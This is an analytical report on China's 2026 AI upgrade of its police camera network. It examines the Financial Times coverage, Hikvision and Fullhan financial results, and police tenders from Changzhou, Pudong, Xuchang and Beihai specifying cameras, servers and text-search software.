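# Hikvision and Huawei AI cameras in China's 2026 police surveillance upgrade

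## The camera network of the 2010s and how it works

Police in China watch streets, stations, schools and village roads through the world's largest network of surveillance cameras. Local governments installed most of the present cameras in the mid-2010s, and analysts estimate that this first generation cost about 300 billion yuan. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that police forces had begun to add newer AI to the network. *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) described cameras that interpret a scene on a built-in chip, warn officers of unusual behaviour and find footage from a typed description.

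The old network could already recognise faces and read number plates, and some of its cameras already had analysis chips, so "AI cameras" do not necessarily let police do anything new. How much the new hardware adds depends on what the older equipment did well and badly.

Hikvision and Huawei are the most prominent companies in the newspaper's account. Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is China's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment. Peterson (2020), in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Hikvision and its rival Dahua lead the world in market share and that both face American export controls and bans on government use. Hikvision's distributors, rather than the company itself, bid for the police contracts that Olcott examined. Huawei, a telecommunications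 company based in Shenzhen, sells cameras and much of the equipment and software that supports them. In its paper on urban police video systems, Huawei lists the parts of such a system as cameras, routers, switches, servers, recorders, display walls, databases, analysis software and management platforms.

### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The Ministry of Public Security, which heads China's police, launched Skynet with the industry ministry in 2005. It grew out of Safe Cities, a broader 2003 programme that also dealt with traffic and disaster warnings. Skynet's planners wanted round-the-clock video of main districts, streets, schools and business centres, and part-time coverage of smaller streets. The network is usually said to have 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* repeats this figure, while Peterson treats it with some caution.

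Chinese state media have claimed that Skynet can scan the whole population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. Peterson contrasts this claim with a remark by a vice president of Megvii, one of China's main face recognition companies, that the technology could not run all day and that scanning more than 1,000 faces at a time would take a supercomputer. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many Skynet cameras can recognise faces. Face recognition was rudimentary when the programme began in 2005.

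Sharp Eyes extended the camera network to the countryside. Its model was Pingyi, a county in Shandong province with a million inhabitants and, according to state media, only about 300 police officers. CSET reports that Pingyi's government began installing cameras in 2013 and had more than 28,500 by 2016, with at least six in even the smallest village. Residents could watch the footage through a box on their television and press a button to call the police. In 2015, nine Party and state bodies made the scheme national. Their targets for 2020 were to cover all "key public areas" with video and to network all the cameras there.

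The division between urban and rural programmes was never strict. Beijing's authorities ordered a city-wide Sharp Eyes platform in 2019, and ChinaFile found little difference between what local governments bought under the two programme names.

The total number of cameras is hard to establish. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* gives 700 million for China, about one for every two people, but warns that estimates vary widely. It also attributes all of them to Skynet, which is 35 times the usual figure for that programme. I can find no support for this in the other accounts.

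ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State* estimates that there are 770 million surveillance cameras worldwide and that 54 percent of them, about 416 million, are in China. CSET gives a figure of more than 200 million public and private cameras in China. KrASIA's *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022* reports the highest figure, a forecast of two cameras per inhabitant.

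The method is part of the problem with these estimates. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019) builds on camera shipments, which the firm has tracked since 2004, and these include shop cameras as well as police ones. Local documents suggest that the police have far fewer cameras than the headline numbers. Beijing's 2019 platform was meant to handle about 200,000 cameras, with room for a million, while Comparitech's ratio gives the city 11 million. Hundreds of millions of cameras of all kinds is a fair guess for the country, but the number that police can view is unknown.

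### What 76,000 purchase notices show

Purchase records are more reliable evidence. In 2020 ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, analysed some 76,000 government notices about surveillance equipment from 2004 to May 2020. Many were tenders, public documents in which an authority states what it wants to buy, the specifications and its budget. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the country's total, bought surveillance equipment.

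Face recognition arrived late and on relatively few cameras. One of the contract award notices from 2009 used the phrase "human face", compared with about 470 from 2019. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras that year, it listed only five as suitable for face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists. By contrast, Xiqiao, a town of 300,000 in Guangdong, ordered 300 face recognition cameras in one year, in addition to more than 1,100 ordinary ones.

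Some buyers wanted software that could do more than identify people. In 2017, police in a district of Harbin sought software to pick out people likely to turn to terrorism. This is an example of predictive policing, the use of data to judge where trouble will occur or who will cause it. Authorities in Zhejiang and Guangxi sought behaviour alerts, which are automatic warnings that footage appears to show a certain type of conduct, such as pacing back and forth.

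ChinaFile concluded that coordination across the system remained "partial at best". More than 8,500 separate state and Party offices were listed as buyers in roughly 22,000 awarded contracts. No single database held the country's surveillance data, and a tracking system could lose its target at the county line. The procurement notices are limited evidence because they record what officials wanted and sometimes what they paid for, but seldom whether the equipment worked once installed. ChinaFile also collected few notices from Xinjiang, where surveillance is heaviest.

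### From the lens to the officer's screen

Two documents from the 2020s make it possible to trace in some detail what happens to a woman's image when she walks into a bus station. Zhejiang Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for the construction of public security video surveillance system* is a draft standard that the provincial police proposed. Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局信息化项目用户需求* lists requirements for the city's central video system. Both were written after the network was first built, but the equipment they describe has to work with that original network.

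The system depends first on what the camera can capture. Zhejiang's draft specifies video of at least 1920 by 1080 pixels at 25 frames per second. At checkpoints, a pedestrian's head must span at least 50 pixels and a number plate at least 100. A camera high above a square may show a crowd well but capture no usable faces. Xiqiao's planners therefore ranked locations by how people move through them. People queue at a security gate, so a camera there captures clear faces one at a time, unlike a camera over a pavement.

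A chip in the camera compresses the video and transmits it. In more capable cameras, the chip also runs recognition software, which is called on-device analysis. The video may then go to a local server, which sits between a group of cameras and the data centre. Zhejiang's draft calls for a server that can analyse at least four video streams at once. The material then travels over a private police video network to a county or district centre, and on to city and provincial platforms. Beijing's 2019 platform was to keep footage for at least 30 days. Officers can watch live video, replay recordings or receive alerts.

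Analysis can run in the camera, in the local server or in the data centre, and the choice depends largely on cost and delay. Central servers are powerful and easy to update, and they can work with any camera whose picture is sharp enough, even if its chip is simple. Engineers rate AI chips in TOPS, trillions of simple arithmetic operations per second, and Shanghai's police asked for at least 40 TOPS on each accelerator card in their face-search servers. But central analysis requires sending the video, and a high-definition stream takes about four megabits a second. If the camera or local server does the analysis, it can send a small record of each face instead. Shanghai's police assume about one kilobyte per record and a peak of 4,000 records a second, which needs no more capacity than eight video streams. Pictures and recordings still take up space, so the actual saving is smaller.

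### Faces, plates and attributes

Face recognition software first finds a face in the frame and crops it. A neural network then turns the cropped image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image so that similar faces get similar numbers. A kilobyte can hold 256 of these numbers at four bytes each. To compare two faces, a computer measures how close their vectors are, commonly by the angle between them, and produces a similarity score.

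Police can identify the woman only if the vector matches one computed from a picture they already hold, such as an identity-card photograph. Without a match, the software can still group her appearances into an anonymous file, and her name can be added later.

A watch list is a stored set of faces or number plates against which the system compares new captures. If the similarity score passes a threshold, an officer gets an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the list but raises the false alarm rate, the share of faces or plates not on the list that the system wrongly flags. Shanghai's police planned for at least 80 million face records a day, and at that volume a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would mean 800 mistaken alerts daily. Officials in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system in 2019 that could hold 999 lists, each with its own threshold.

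For people whom the police class as "key persons", the comparison also involves the ministry. The category is flexible, and one city in Gansu included former prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental disorders and petitioners. Under the procedure in Shanghai's document, the ministry sends these people's encrypted feature vectors to the city, whose servers compare them with local captures. The city reports any match to the ministry, which looks up the person's identity and sends it back. Sightings must reach the ministry within two hours.

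Number plates are easier to match than faces, which can only be matched by degree of similarity. Software reads a plate's characters as text, so police can search for an exact plate and look up the registered owner, although even a correctly read plate may be false.

Attributes are labels from a fixed list that software attaches to a detected person or vehicle. Zhejiang's draft lists sex, clothing style and colour, glasses, backpack, hat and mask for people, and type, colour and make for vehicles. Attributes help when no face is visible, but they only narrow a search, since thousands of people in a city may wear a dark coat and carry a backpack on the same morning.

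### Where the old network fell short

The cameras' most obvious weakness is their age. A person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that years of hot, humid summers have damaged cameras from the mid-2010s. Replacement has probably been slow. According to ICTbusiness' *Video Surveillance Market Grew 4.3 Percent in 2025*, China's market for surveillance equipment shrank in 2025 for the fourth year running, partly because public budgets were tight. Peterson says that adding face recognition to old cameras results in poorer images or slower responses.

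Separate software platforms are a harder problem, because connecting two systems does not make their data compatible. Feature vectors from one company's algorithm generally cannot be compared with those from another's. Police in Shanghai, which has 16 districts, had to merge files from different suppliers. Their requirements allowed vectors to be compared directly when two systems used the same algorithm. When the algorithms differed and a file had no confirmed identity, the central system had to compute a new vector from a representative photograph.

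Links between levels of government lagged too. The ministry told local forces in 2020 to connect to its key-person system, but Shanghai's police wrote in 2022 or later that they had still not built the equipment for this on the relevant network. In 2026 the city's Changning district was still working on more basic connections. Shanghai Public Security Bureau Changning Branch's *上海市公安局长宁分局新一代视频联网设备配套升级改造项目招标需求文件*, a tender for networking equipment, describes a video system that could not connect to cameras from outside the police and had little ability to share footage with other government departments.

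The third weakness is search. A Hikvision executive told Olcott that police had needed to review footage by hand, and the newspaper reported that the earlier system could retrieve video automatically only from a corresponding image. This is somewhat overstated, since police could also search by plate and by any attributes the software had recorded. But they did have to review footage by hand in the common case where a witness remembered a detail that none of these searches covered. Suppose a man left a station pushing a broken bicycle, and 20 cameras cover the streets around it. Three hours from each camera makes 60 hours of video, which would take one officer 15 hours to watch at four times normal speed. Text search addresses this case by letting police find footage by typing a description in their own words. It depends on a multimodal model, an AI model trained on images and text together,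 which can match one with the other.

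## The Financial Times investigation, its budgets and its sources

In the *Financial Times* in 2026, Olcott quoted a Hikvision executive as saying that Chinese police can now find footage by typing a description. Olcott, reporting from Beijing, worked from public procurement documents and interviews. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, including Hikvision staff and other people who know the company's business or its contracts. Two outside experts speak under their own names.

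The article is vague about its sample. Olcott refers in one place to more than a dozen procurement documents and in another to 12 tenders. Both can be true, since some procurement documents are not tenders, but Olcott does not explain the difference. Olcott also does not describe how the search for tenders worked, what period it covered or how many documents it left out. Because a search for tenders that mention AI returns only those tenders, the sample can show that local authorities are making such purchases, but not what share of police spending they account for.

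The article's main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Local authorities are ordering cameras with behaviour alerts and attribute recognition | Tenders, two of which Olcott describes |
| Budgets run from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district | Tenders |
| Hikvision's distributors bid for the contracts | Not stated, probably the tenders |
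| Officers can find footage with a typed prompt | A Hikvision executive |
| The first deployments are in dense city areas, including zones around military and government sites | Unnamed industry insiders |
| Police in Hangzhou already use the new equipment and save time | Unnamed industry executives |
| New cameras cost up to three times as much as older equipment | A Hikvision salesperson |
| Government spending will rise rapidly | One person familiar with Hikvision's business |
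| Fullhan, a Shanghai chip company, supplies Hikvision | One person with direct knowledge |
| Fullhan is growing rapidly because of the upgrade | Fullhan's financial disclosures |
| The first generation of equipment cost 300 billion yuan | Unnamed analysts |
| The old system is bad at reading the intentions of people whom police are not already watching | Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College |
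| The philosophy behind Chinese surveillance is becoming more comprehensive | Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch |

The interviewees include no police officers or ministry officials. The people who praise the equipment work in the industry that sells it, and in the official statement Olcott quotes, Hikvision refers to efficiency but not to any police contract. The salesperson is more credible, because telling a reporter that the new cameras are expensive and that customers hesitate does not help the company. Anonymity is understandable for people discussing police contracts with a foreign newspaper, but it means readers cannot tell whether two of the unnamed sources are the same person.

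Olcott makes the article's boldest claim in its opening sentence, writing that the overhaul gives the state more automated powers to "predict potential unrest in real time". But the examples that follow are alerts for erratic driving, a crowd building up, unauthorised entry and a person lingering by a bridge, which may be a sign of suicidal intent. In each case the camera responds to something already happening. A crowd alert might give officers a few minutes' warning of a protest, but that is far short of predicting where one will start. Pei's comment is about the weakness of the old system, so it is not evidence that the new one can predict unrest either.

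### Yaodu and Datong

Olcott describes two of the tenders. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, set aside 900,000 yuan, about $132,000, for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that detects abnormal behaviour and sends alerts. The Datong police force's tender has a long list of Hikvision technology, including AI cameras that identify a person's sex, posture and clothing.

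Neither tender, as Olcott describes it, includes anything that police could not have ordered before. ChinaFile found requests for behaviour alerts from 2020 or earlier, and sex and clothing are ordinary attributes. Posture may be new, but it too can be a label from a fixed list. The newer software may do these jobs much better. A requirement to detect "abnormal behaviour" could refer to a crude motion rule from 2017 or a multimodal model from 2026, and only the technical specifications would show which.

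Text search most clearly separates the new generation from the old, but Olcott does not report it as a requirement in either tender. The full documents may include it. The article's evidence that police can search this way comes from the Hikvision executive.

Sales through distributors can make the equipment harder to trace. A police force can ask for Hikvision products by name while several distributors compete to supply them. The winner signs the contract with the police and buys the cameras from Hikvision. The award notice would then name the distributor, so a count of contracts won by Hikvision would miss the sale.

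Olcott mentions Huawei only once, alongside Hikvision, as one of the Chinese groups that have released products with computer vision and large language models over the past two years. The article's specific details about manufacturers all concern Hikvision. It includes no Huawei tender, product, price or employee, so evidence of Huawei's part in the police upgrade has to come from other sources.

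### Small budgets after a large first bill

Yaodu's 900,000 yuan works out at an average of about 5,140 yuan per camera, but the cameras themselves cost less if the sum also pays for mounts, cables, software and installation. The analysis may run in software on a server rather than inside the cameras.

Yaodu's order, at just under 1 million yuan, is probably at the bottom of the range that Olcott found, and the top was about 10 million. The 300 billion yuan for the first generation is a national total, so comparing it with these local budgets requires a per-county figure. ChinaFile counted 998 counties as a third of China's total, which implies about 3,000 nationwide. Spread evenly across them, 300 billion yuan is roughly 100 million per county. The budgets in the tenders are between 1 and 10 percent of that.

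Replacing Pingyi's 28,500 cameras at Yaodu's average price per camera would cost about 147 million yuan, nearly 15 times the largest budget in the sample. At the same price, ten million yuan would buy about 1,900 cameras. That is a large order for a town (Xiqiao ordered about 1,400 in a year) but only a small part of a county's network.

Olcott infers that authorities are adding AI functions to the existing network rather than rebuilding it, which is the most sensible reading of the numbers. Most of a camera network is poles, power, cables, storage and software platforms, and an authority that keeps these can spend a small budget on new cameras for the places it cares about most. Olcott's inference also fits the industry insiders' account of first deployments around government and military sites. According to Olcott, some authorities keep even the old cameras and replace only the local servers.

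The inference is uncertain. A district may issue several tenders over a few years, and five tenders of 10 million yuan each would total half the first-generation average. City and provincial police also pay for central platforms from their own budgets, and a sample of district tenders could miss that spending. The 300 billion yuan figure is an estimate by analysts whom Olcott does not name, and the article does not explain how they reached it.

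Price is another reason for authorities to buy selectively. The Hikvision salesperson said some were reluctant to replace all their cameras because newer AI models could cost up to three times more than older equipment. At that maximum, a fixed budget would buy a third as many new cameras as old ones.

Olcott also reports that some local governments short of money delayed payments on existing contracts or failed to make them. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang. One person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems had triggered the decision, but that explanation rests on this person's account alone. American export controls on Hikvision are another possible motive, and both may have contributed.

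Hikvision's accounts make the general complaint about payment plausible. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists customers' declining ability to pay among the company's main financial risks. In *Earnings have rebounded from their lows*, the business writer Li (2026) reports that the money customers owed Hikvision fell by 7.77 billion yuan, or 19 percent, in 2025, after managers tightened collection from the second half of 2024. These figures show that Hikvision had become less willing to wait for payment, but they cover all its customers, so they don't show how much local governments owed.

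### Checking the claims against company accounts

Two of the article's claims can be compared with the companies' published accounts. One is that government investment is set to rise rapidly, which should eventually show up in Hikvision's sales to the Chinese public sector. The other is that Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, which Olcott's source named as Hikvision's chip supplier, is growing quickly because of the upgrade.

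Hikvision divides its main business in China into three groups, which serve public bodies, larger enterprises, and small and medium businesses. Li writes that the public-sector group handles police, transport and smart city work, including Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and was once the company's largest. The table lists the public-sector group's revenue, as reported by Li and Hikvision, alongside Fullhan's results from Stock Analysis' financial data page, *Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics Co., Ltd. (SHE:300613)*.

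| Year | Hikvision's public-sector revenue in China (billion yuan) | Fullhan's revenue (billion yuan) | Fullhan's net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.16 | 1.72 | 364 |
| 2022 | 16.14 | 2.11 | 398 |
| 2023 | 15.35 | 1.82 | 252 |
| 2024 | 13.47 | 1.79 | 258 |
| 2025 | 12.91 | 1.69 | 145 |

Hikvision's public-sector revenue fell every year after 2021, and in 2025 it was a third below its 2021 level. The decline steepened during 2025. According to a stockbroker's note of August 2025, this revenue was 5.57 billion yuan in the first half, down 2 percent from a year earlier. Subtracting the first-half figures from the annual totals gives a fall of about 6 percent in the second half.

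The group now brings in only 14 percent of Hikvision's revenue. Hikvision had already reported in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that overseas sales and newer businesses had together overtaken its three domestic groups for the first time. Some of these newer businesses, such as robotics and car electronics, have little to do with police cameras. Growth in Hikvision's total revenue or profit is therefore poor evidence about police demand.

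Because distributors handle police purchases, some could be hidden in another part of the accounts, but probably not on any large scale, since none of the three domestic groups grew in 2025. Revenue from larger enterprises also fell, by 3 percent, and revenue from small and medium businesses fell by 26 percent. Li attributes much of the steeper fall to distributors running down their stocks, which might conceal some continuing sales to final customers.

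Police may have been upgrading their cameras even as Hikvision's revenue fell. The public-sector figure also covers traffic systems and other city projects, which governments may have cut while police bought more AI cameras. Hikvision was also giving up some business by choice. *看好主业复苏和 AI 开启新成长曲线*, a research note from the brokerage Huatai Securities (黄, 陈 and 于, 2026), credits part of the company's better profit margin to its exit from low-margin orders. Competitors could have picked up some of that work, but ICTbusiness found that China's whole market for surveillance equipment shrank in 2025, which makes a boom in their sales unlikely. Police spending on AI cameras that year was too small to make up for cuts elsewhere.

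Hikvision's total revenue rose nearly 12 percent year on year to 20.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. 黄 and colleagues report that all three domestic groups grew. For the public-sector group, this growth followed four years of decline. It is the best support in the accounts for the claim, made by a person who spoke to Olcott, that investment would increase rapidly.

The Huatai analysts, however, credit better management, a general recovery in demand, AI products whose sales had accelerated from quarter to quarter, and higher prices for memory and other components, which Hikvision passed on to customers. They do not say how much each contributed or how fast the public-sector group grew. They also have a reason to be optimistic, since their firm recommends Hikvision's shares and its group owns at least 1 percent of the company.

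Hikvision says it launched hundreds of products with large AI models in 2025. According to Li, the company estimates that such products can raise its gross margin, the share of the sale price left after production costs, by a few percentage points to more than ten. This fits the salesperson's remark about more expensive cameras. But neither Li nor the Huatai analysts give a revenue figure for these products. The range also includes X-ray and radar equipment, and its buyers include factories as well as police.

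### Fullhan's late surge

Most of the evidence did not yet support Olcott's statement about Fullhan. Chinese companies had been releasing the new AI products for about two years when Olcott wrote, yet Fullhan's revenue fell in both 2024 and 2025. FilingReader's *Fullhan Microelectronics profit plunges 78% despite credit boost* (2025) describes a particularly bad first half of 2025, with revenue down 14 percent and net profit of just 23 million yuan.

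The improvement Olcott could have seen was recent. Fullhan's revenue for the 12 months to March 2026 was about 240 million yuan higher than for calendar 2025, so first-quarter revenue rose by that amount from a year earlier. This was one strong quarter after three years of falling sales, which is weak evidence of "rapid growth".

Later results confirmed the growth. 富瀚微's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the half-year summary Fullhan published under its Chinese name in August, reports revenue of 1.46 billion yuan for the first six months of 2026, 113 percent more than a year earlier. Net profit rose from 23 million to 350 million yuan, more than twice the profit for the whole of 2025. The weak first half of 2025 makes these increases look larger, but revenue was also about 46 percent higher than in the second half of 2025.

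The summary does not explain the growth or break it down by customer, so it does not show whether police cameras caused the surge. Even if most of the new chips went to Hikvision, many could have ended up in cameras for shops or for export, since 37 percent of Hikvision's 2025 revenue came from abroad. Higher prices may also account for part of the increase. Li notes that storage products had been getting more expensive since October 2025 and that prices of other electronic components had also risen, so a chip company's revenue could rise faster than the number of chips it sold.

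Hikvision's annual report does not confirm the connection between the two companies, because it lists the five largest suppliers by amount and not by name. The largest received 2.3 billion yuan in 2025, which is more than Fullhan's entire revenue, so Fullhan was not the largest supplier.

Fullhan's operations used 87 million yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, after bringing in 358 million a year earlier, even though its reported profit had risen fifteenfold. Companies often show this pattern when they build up stock for expected orders or when customers have taken delivery but not yet paid. Either would be compatible with an upgrade wave, but a build-up of stock would not show that cameras had been installed.

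The accounts show no upgrade wave in 2025. They show a sharp recovery at both companies in 2026, which is consistent with such a wave, but no figure ties the recovery to the police.

### Twelve tenders and "millions" of cameras

The twelve tenders were worth at most about 10 million yuan each, or at most about 120 million yuan in total. At Yaodu's average cost per camera, that would pay for about 23,000 cameras, while China has hundreds of millions of cameras of all kinds. ChinaFile used some 76,000 procurement notices to describe the earlier build-up. Olcott's sample shows that authorities in several places want the new functions, but estimating the national rate of adoption would require a systematic count of tenders, including those for ordinary cameras without AI.

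A tender also comes early in a purchase. The authority must then choose a bidder, sign a contract, take delivery and test the equipment, and it can cancel or cut the order. Local governments are already behind on their payments, so some of these projects may never be finished. After installation, officers may rely on the alerts, ignore them or switch them off because too many are false. The article's only evidence about use is the industry executives' remark that the equipment "saves a lot of time" in Hangzhou, with no figure for hours saved or cases solved.

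Some retellings leave out these limits. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* opens with local authorities equipping "millions of old cameras" with computer vision and language models, but Olcott gives no count of upgraded cameras. At Yaodu's average, one million would cost more than 5 billion yuan, over 40 times the maximum possible total of the 12 tenders. New local servers could bring AI to many old cameras for less money, so a large number is still possible. The Decoder's sentence is also unclear about how the upgrade works. In Olcott's account, the AI runs either in new cameras or in new servers behind the old ones, which stay unchanged.

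Security Today's *China is building the world’s largest AI-powered surveillance system* calls the upgrade the largest in the system's history. Olcott calls it the "most significant push in years", so earlier ones may have been bigger, and the budgets in the tenders are far smaller than the cost of the first build. The same retelling says the camera network relied on face recognition from the outset, which does not fit the purchase notices ChinaFile collected.

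## What police purchase documents specify

The purchase documents that Chinese police publish are much more specific than Olcott's brief descriptions of two tenders. Five of them, from four cities, list camera models, chip speeds, server cards and permitted error rates, and one gives the price of every pole and bracket. None of the five is known to be among the 12 tenders behind the *Financial Times* article. One from Shanghai's Pudong district could be, judging by its date and budget, but police in Xuchang scheduled their bid opening for August 2026, three months after the article appeared.

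### Changzhou's cameras of 2022

In December 2022 the police in Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, held a tender for cameras and software to connect them. The resulting contract, the Changzhou Public Security Bureau's *常州市公安局视频监控建设联网工程项目合同*, was worth 15.88 million yuan. It is good evidence about the older generation of cameras because it lists each camera's model, chip speed and price, and because the police had already chosen the supplier.

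| Camera | Chip speed (TOPS) | What the chip does | Number | Price each (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision low-light camera | 0.7 | Unspecified "smart algorithms" | 40 | 920 |
| Hikvision face camera, 4 megapixels | 1 | Tracks up to 40 faces at once and sends the best picture of each | 30 | 1,700 |
| Hikvision face camera, 8 megapixels | 2 | The same | 22 | 2,395 |
| Hikvision "fully structured" camera, 4 megapixels | 2 | Detects faces, bodies, bicycles and vehicles and extracts their attributes | 13 | 3,380 |
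| Hikvision "fully structured" camera, 8 megapixels | 4 | The same | 42 | 4,200 |
| Hikvision wireless camera | 2 | Captures faces, pedestrians and vehicles and sends them over 4G | 250 | 3,500 |
| Mingjing portable camera | 1 | Compares faces with a stored list of 100,000 | 31 | 21,500 |

"Fully structured" means that the camera turns whatever it detects into searchable records. The 8-megapixel model has a wide-angle lens and a zoom lens. Its chip tracks each person or vehicle through the scene, picks the best picture and adds attributes. For a face, these include sex, age, expression, glasses, mask and beard. The chip also links each face to the body or vehicle captured at the same time, so an officer can use a face to find the person's clothes or car.

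The portable Mingjing camera does even more of its processing on the device, comparing passers-by with its own watch list without needing a server for each comparison. Its chip runs at only 1 TOPS. Police can fix the camera to a car or a wall for a few hours.

On-device analysis is therefore not new. Datong's police asked for cameras that can identify sex and clothing, and they could have bought much of that capability from Hikvision in 2022 for about 4,000 yuan per camera. But none of Changzhou's camera specifications mentions a typed description or a large model. The cameras' few behaviour functions follow fixed rules, such as raising an alarm when someone crosses a line or enters a marked area.

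Changzhou's police also wanted the wireless cameras placed over passages where people walk in one direction, normally no more than 2.5 metres above the ground, with at least 100 lux of light on the front of the face. The installer had to post a notice under each camera telling people that they had entered a public face recognition area.

### Poles, cables and software

The city bought 565 cameras for 2.88 million yuan, which was 18 percent of the contract. Hikvision made 512 of them, which cost 1.74 million yuan.

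In the price list, the 242 fixed cameras cost 776,000 yuan, or about 3,200 each. Poles, brackets, cabinets, network switches, cables, digging, signs and electricity cost another 1.56 million, or about 6,450 per camera. A pole with its concrete base cost 4,000 yuan, almost as much as the most expensive fully structured camera.

Software accounted for 5.19 million yuan, a third of the contract. One reason is that the police keep three separate networks, for outside organisations' cameras, their own cameras and internal police work, and paid for a video platform on each. They bought a live-viewing module three times, at 30,000 yuan each time. Custom programming cost 16,000 yuan per person per month.

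Changzhou spent more on connecting other people's cameras than on buying its own. Such connections can give a police force access to far more cameras than it buys. The contractor was to link the existing video systems of 1,368 outside sites to the nearest police stations for 3.53 million yuan, or about 2,600 yuan per site, excluding fibre rental. The contract does not give the number of cameras at these sites, but two of the platforms had to be able to manage 500,000 video channels each.

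These proportions help explain the small budgets that Olcott found. A fixed camera in Changzhou cost about 9,700 yuan, including installation. If the camera alone tripled in price, the largest increase that Olcott's Hikvision salesperson gave, a new site would cost about 16,100 yuan, two-thirds more than before. On an existing pole with power and a network connection, police would pay about 9,600 yuan for the camera and a little more to fit it. Yaodu's average of 5,140 yuan per camera is about half what Changzhou paid for a complete fixed site, so Yaodu was probably reusing poles and cables, buying cheap cameras or both.

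### Pudong's models for finding the right camera

Shanghai Public Security Bureau Pudong Branch's *视频图像解析算力扩充* (2026) is a tender published in April with a price limit of 2.4 million yuan. It covers eight servers to analyse video and a ninth to store the resulting features, but no cameras. Each server must have at least four accelerator cards, and each card must reach at least 140 TOPS and have 48 gigabytes of memory.

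The eight analysis servers thus have a combined rated speed of at least 4,480 TOPS, equal to that of 1,120 of Changzhou's fastest cameras. Grouping the chips in servers also lets police run a large model that needs far more memory and speed than one of those cameras had.

The main use that Pudong's police describe is a new way to choose which camera to watch. A vision model first uses each camera's video to label what it covers. An officer then types or speaks a request, a language model interprets it, and the system selects suitable cameras. The police list security for major events, protection of important people and patrols as occasions for such requests. For example, an officer preparing a motorcade might ask for every camera with a clear view of a bridge approach instead of searching a map or a list of camera names.

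Pudong's model finds cameras by their usual view, which takes much less computing power than using text to find a moment in recorded footage. A fixed camera's view seldom changes, so a model can label it from a few frames and move on to the next camera. Eight servers could in principle label thousands of cameras this way. To raise alerts or index everyone who passes, a model would have to analyse each camera's stream continuously.

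Pudong's police want to use the servers for more than video. They also want to use large models with their databases and in administrative work, where they complain that the district's policies are specialised and change quickly. They do not divide the computing power between these uses.

The tender gives exact hardware requirements but sets no minimum accuracy for camera labels, no number of cameras to cover and no maximum response time. A contractor could therefore meet every numerical requirement with a system that often suggests the wrong camera. Bidders must also supply, install and adjust the servers and make them work with the district's existing applications.

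### Xuchang's separate search equipment

Police in Xuchang, a city in Henan province, explicitly asked for text search. Xuchang Public Security Bureau's *许昌市公安局视频侦查装备采购项目* (2026) has a budget of 2.62 million yuan for search software, servers, a portable search device for crime scenes, storage and a control room. It too includes no cameras. The software has to work with two camera platforms the police already run, one from Huawei and one from Uniview, a Hangzhou competitor of Hikvision.

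The software, which runs entirely on servers, must turn text and pictures into feature vectors and find scenes that match a typed description. It must also let officers write alerts in ordinary language for live scenes. An officer could therefore describe a situation for which the supplier had never prepared a category. This is the clearest departure from Changzhou's fixed rules in any of the five documents.

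Most of the other requirements extend older techniques, though some are demanding. The software has to find full-length images of a person from a picture of their upper body. It also has to match a cyclist to the same person on foot, a daytime image to a night-time one, and a view from the front to one from behind. Officers can also search by a fixed list of attributes, including ten clothing colours and patterns such as stripes, checks and floral prints. Another function groups sightings of unidentified passers-by into files and records pairs of people who repeatedly appear together.

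Xuchang's police set more tests than Pudong's. The software must detect at least 99.5 percent of the human bodies in the footage, and fewer than 1 percent of its detections may be wrong. A search by body image through ten million stored records must take no more than a second on average. But the police set no error rate for the two new functions, typed searches and plain-language alerts.

The system must analyse at least 200 live streams, and officers can choose which cameras to include. To get through recordings quickly, they can shift computing power from live video to stored files. The required speed for stored video is at least 200 times normal playback. At that rate, the 60 hours of footage in the case of the man with the broken bicycle would take 18 minutes to process instead of 15 hours of an officer's time, though someone would still have to check the results.

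### Beihai and Shanghai work mainly with pictures

The largest numbers are for systems that look rather conventional. In 北海市公安局's *北海平安城市三期2026—2028年运维服务项目*, the police of Beihai, a coastal city in Guangxi, order three years of maintenance and an expansion of the platform that traces people's movements. The platform's capacity is to rise from 3,122 to 9,322 channels, and from 7.7 million to 24.5 million images a day.

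The Beihai Public Security Bureau (北海市公安局) calls all of these "biometric images". Of the 16.8 million that the expansion adds, 10 million are for what the police call identity confidence, a step that attaches a real identity to an anonymous file. The 24.5 million figure is a daily capacity for processing images, not a count of different people, and it far exceeds Beihai's population. The same person may pass several cameras, and each pass may produce several pictures.

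Only 322 of the 9,322 channels carry video for the platform to analyse. The other 9,000 carry pictures that cameras or other equipment have already extracted, which keeps the central workload small. The added images average about 194 a second over a day, and the police ask for as few as 20 accelerator cards comparable to Nvidia's T4, released in 2018. The older kind of on-device analysis makes such an expansion affordable.

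The order for new cameras is much smaller, covering two-lens models for at least ten sites that the police will choose later. Beihai's separate Skynet service covers 3,560 cameras and provides for replacing about 80 of them, along a single avenue. Much of the work in Beihai is maintaining old equipment. The contractor must keep at least 97 percent of the cameras online, and a camera with leaves in front of its lens counts as offline.

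Shanghai's central system, which the police call City Eye, works similarly on a larger scale. In undated requirements, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau plans for at least 40,000 places where cameras capture faces and another 40,000 where they capture vehicles. But the servers for the bureau's own units need to analyse only 500 live video streams and 300 streams of face pictures. District systems and cameras must therefore do most of the initial detection, while the central machines mainly compare and combine the results.

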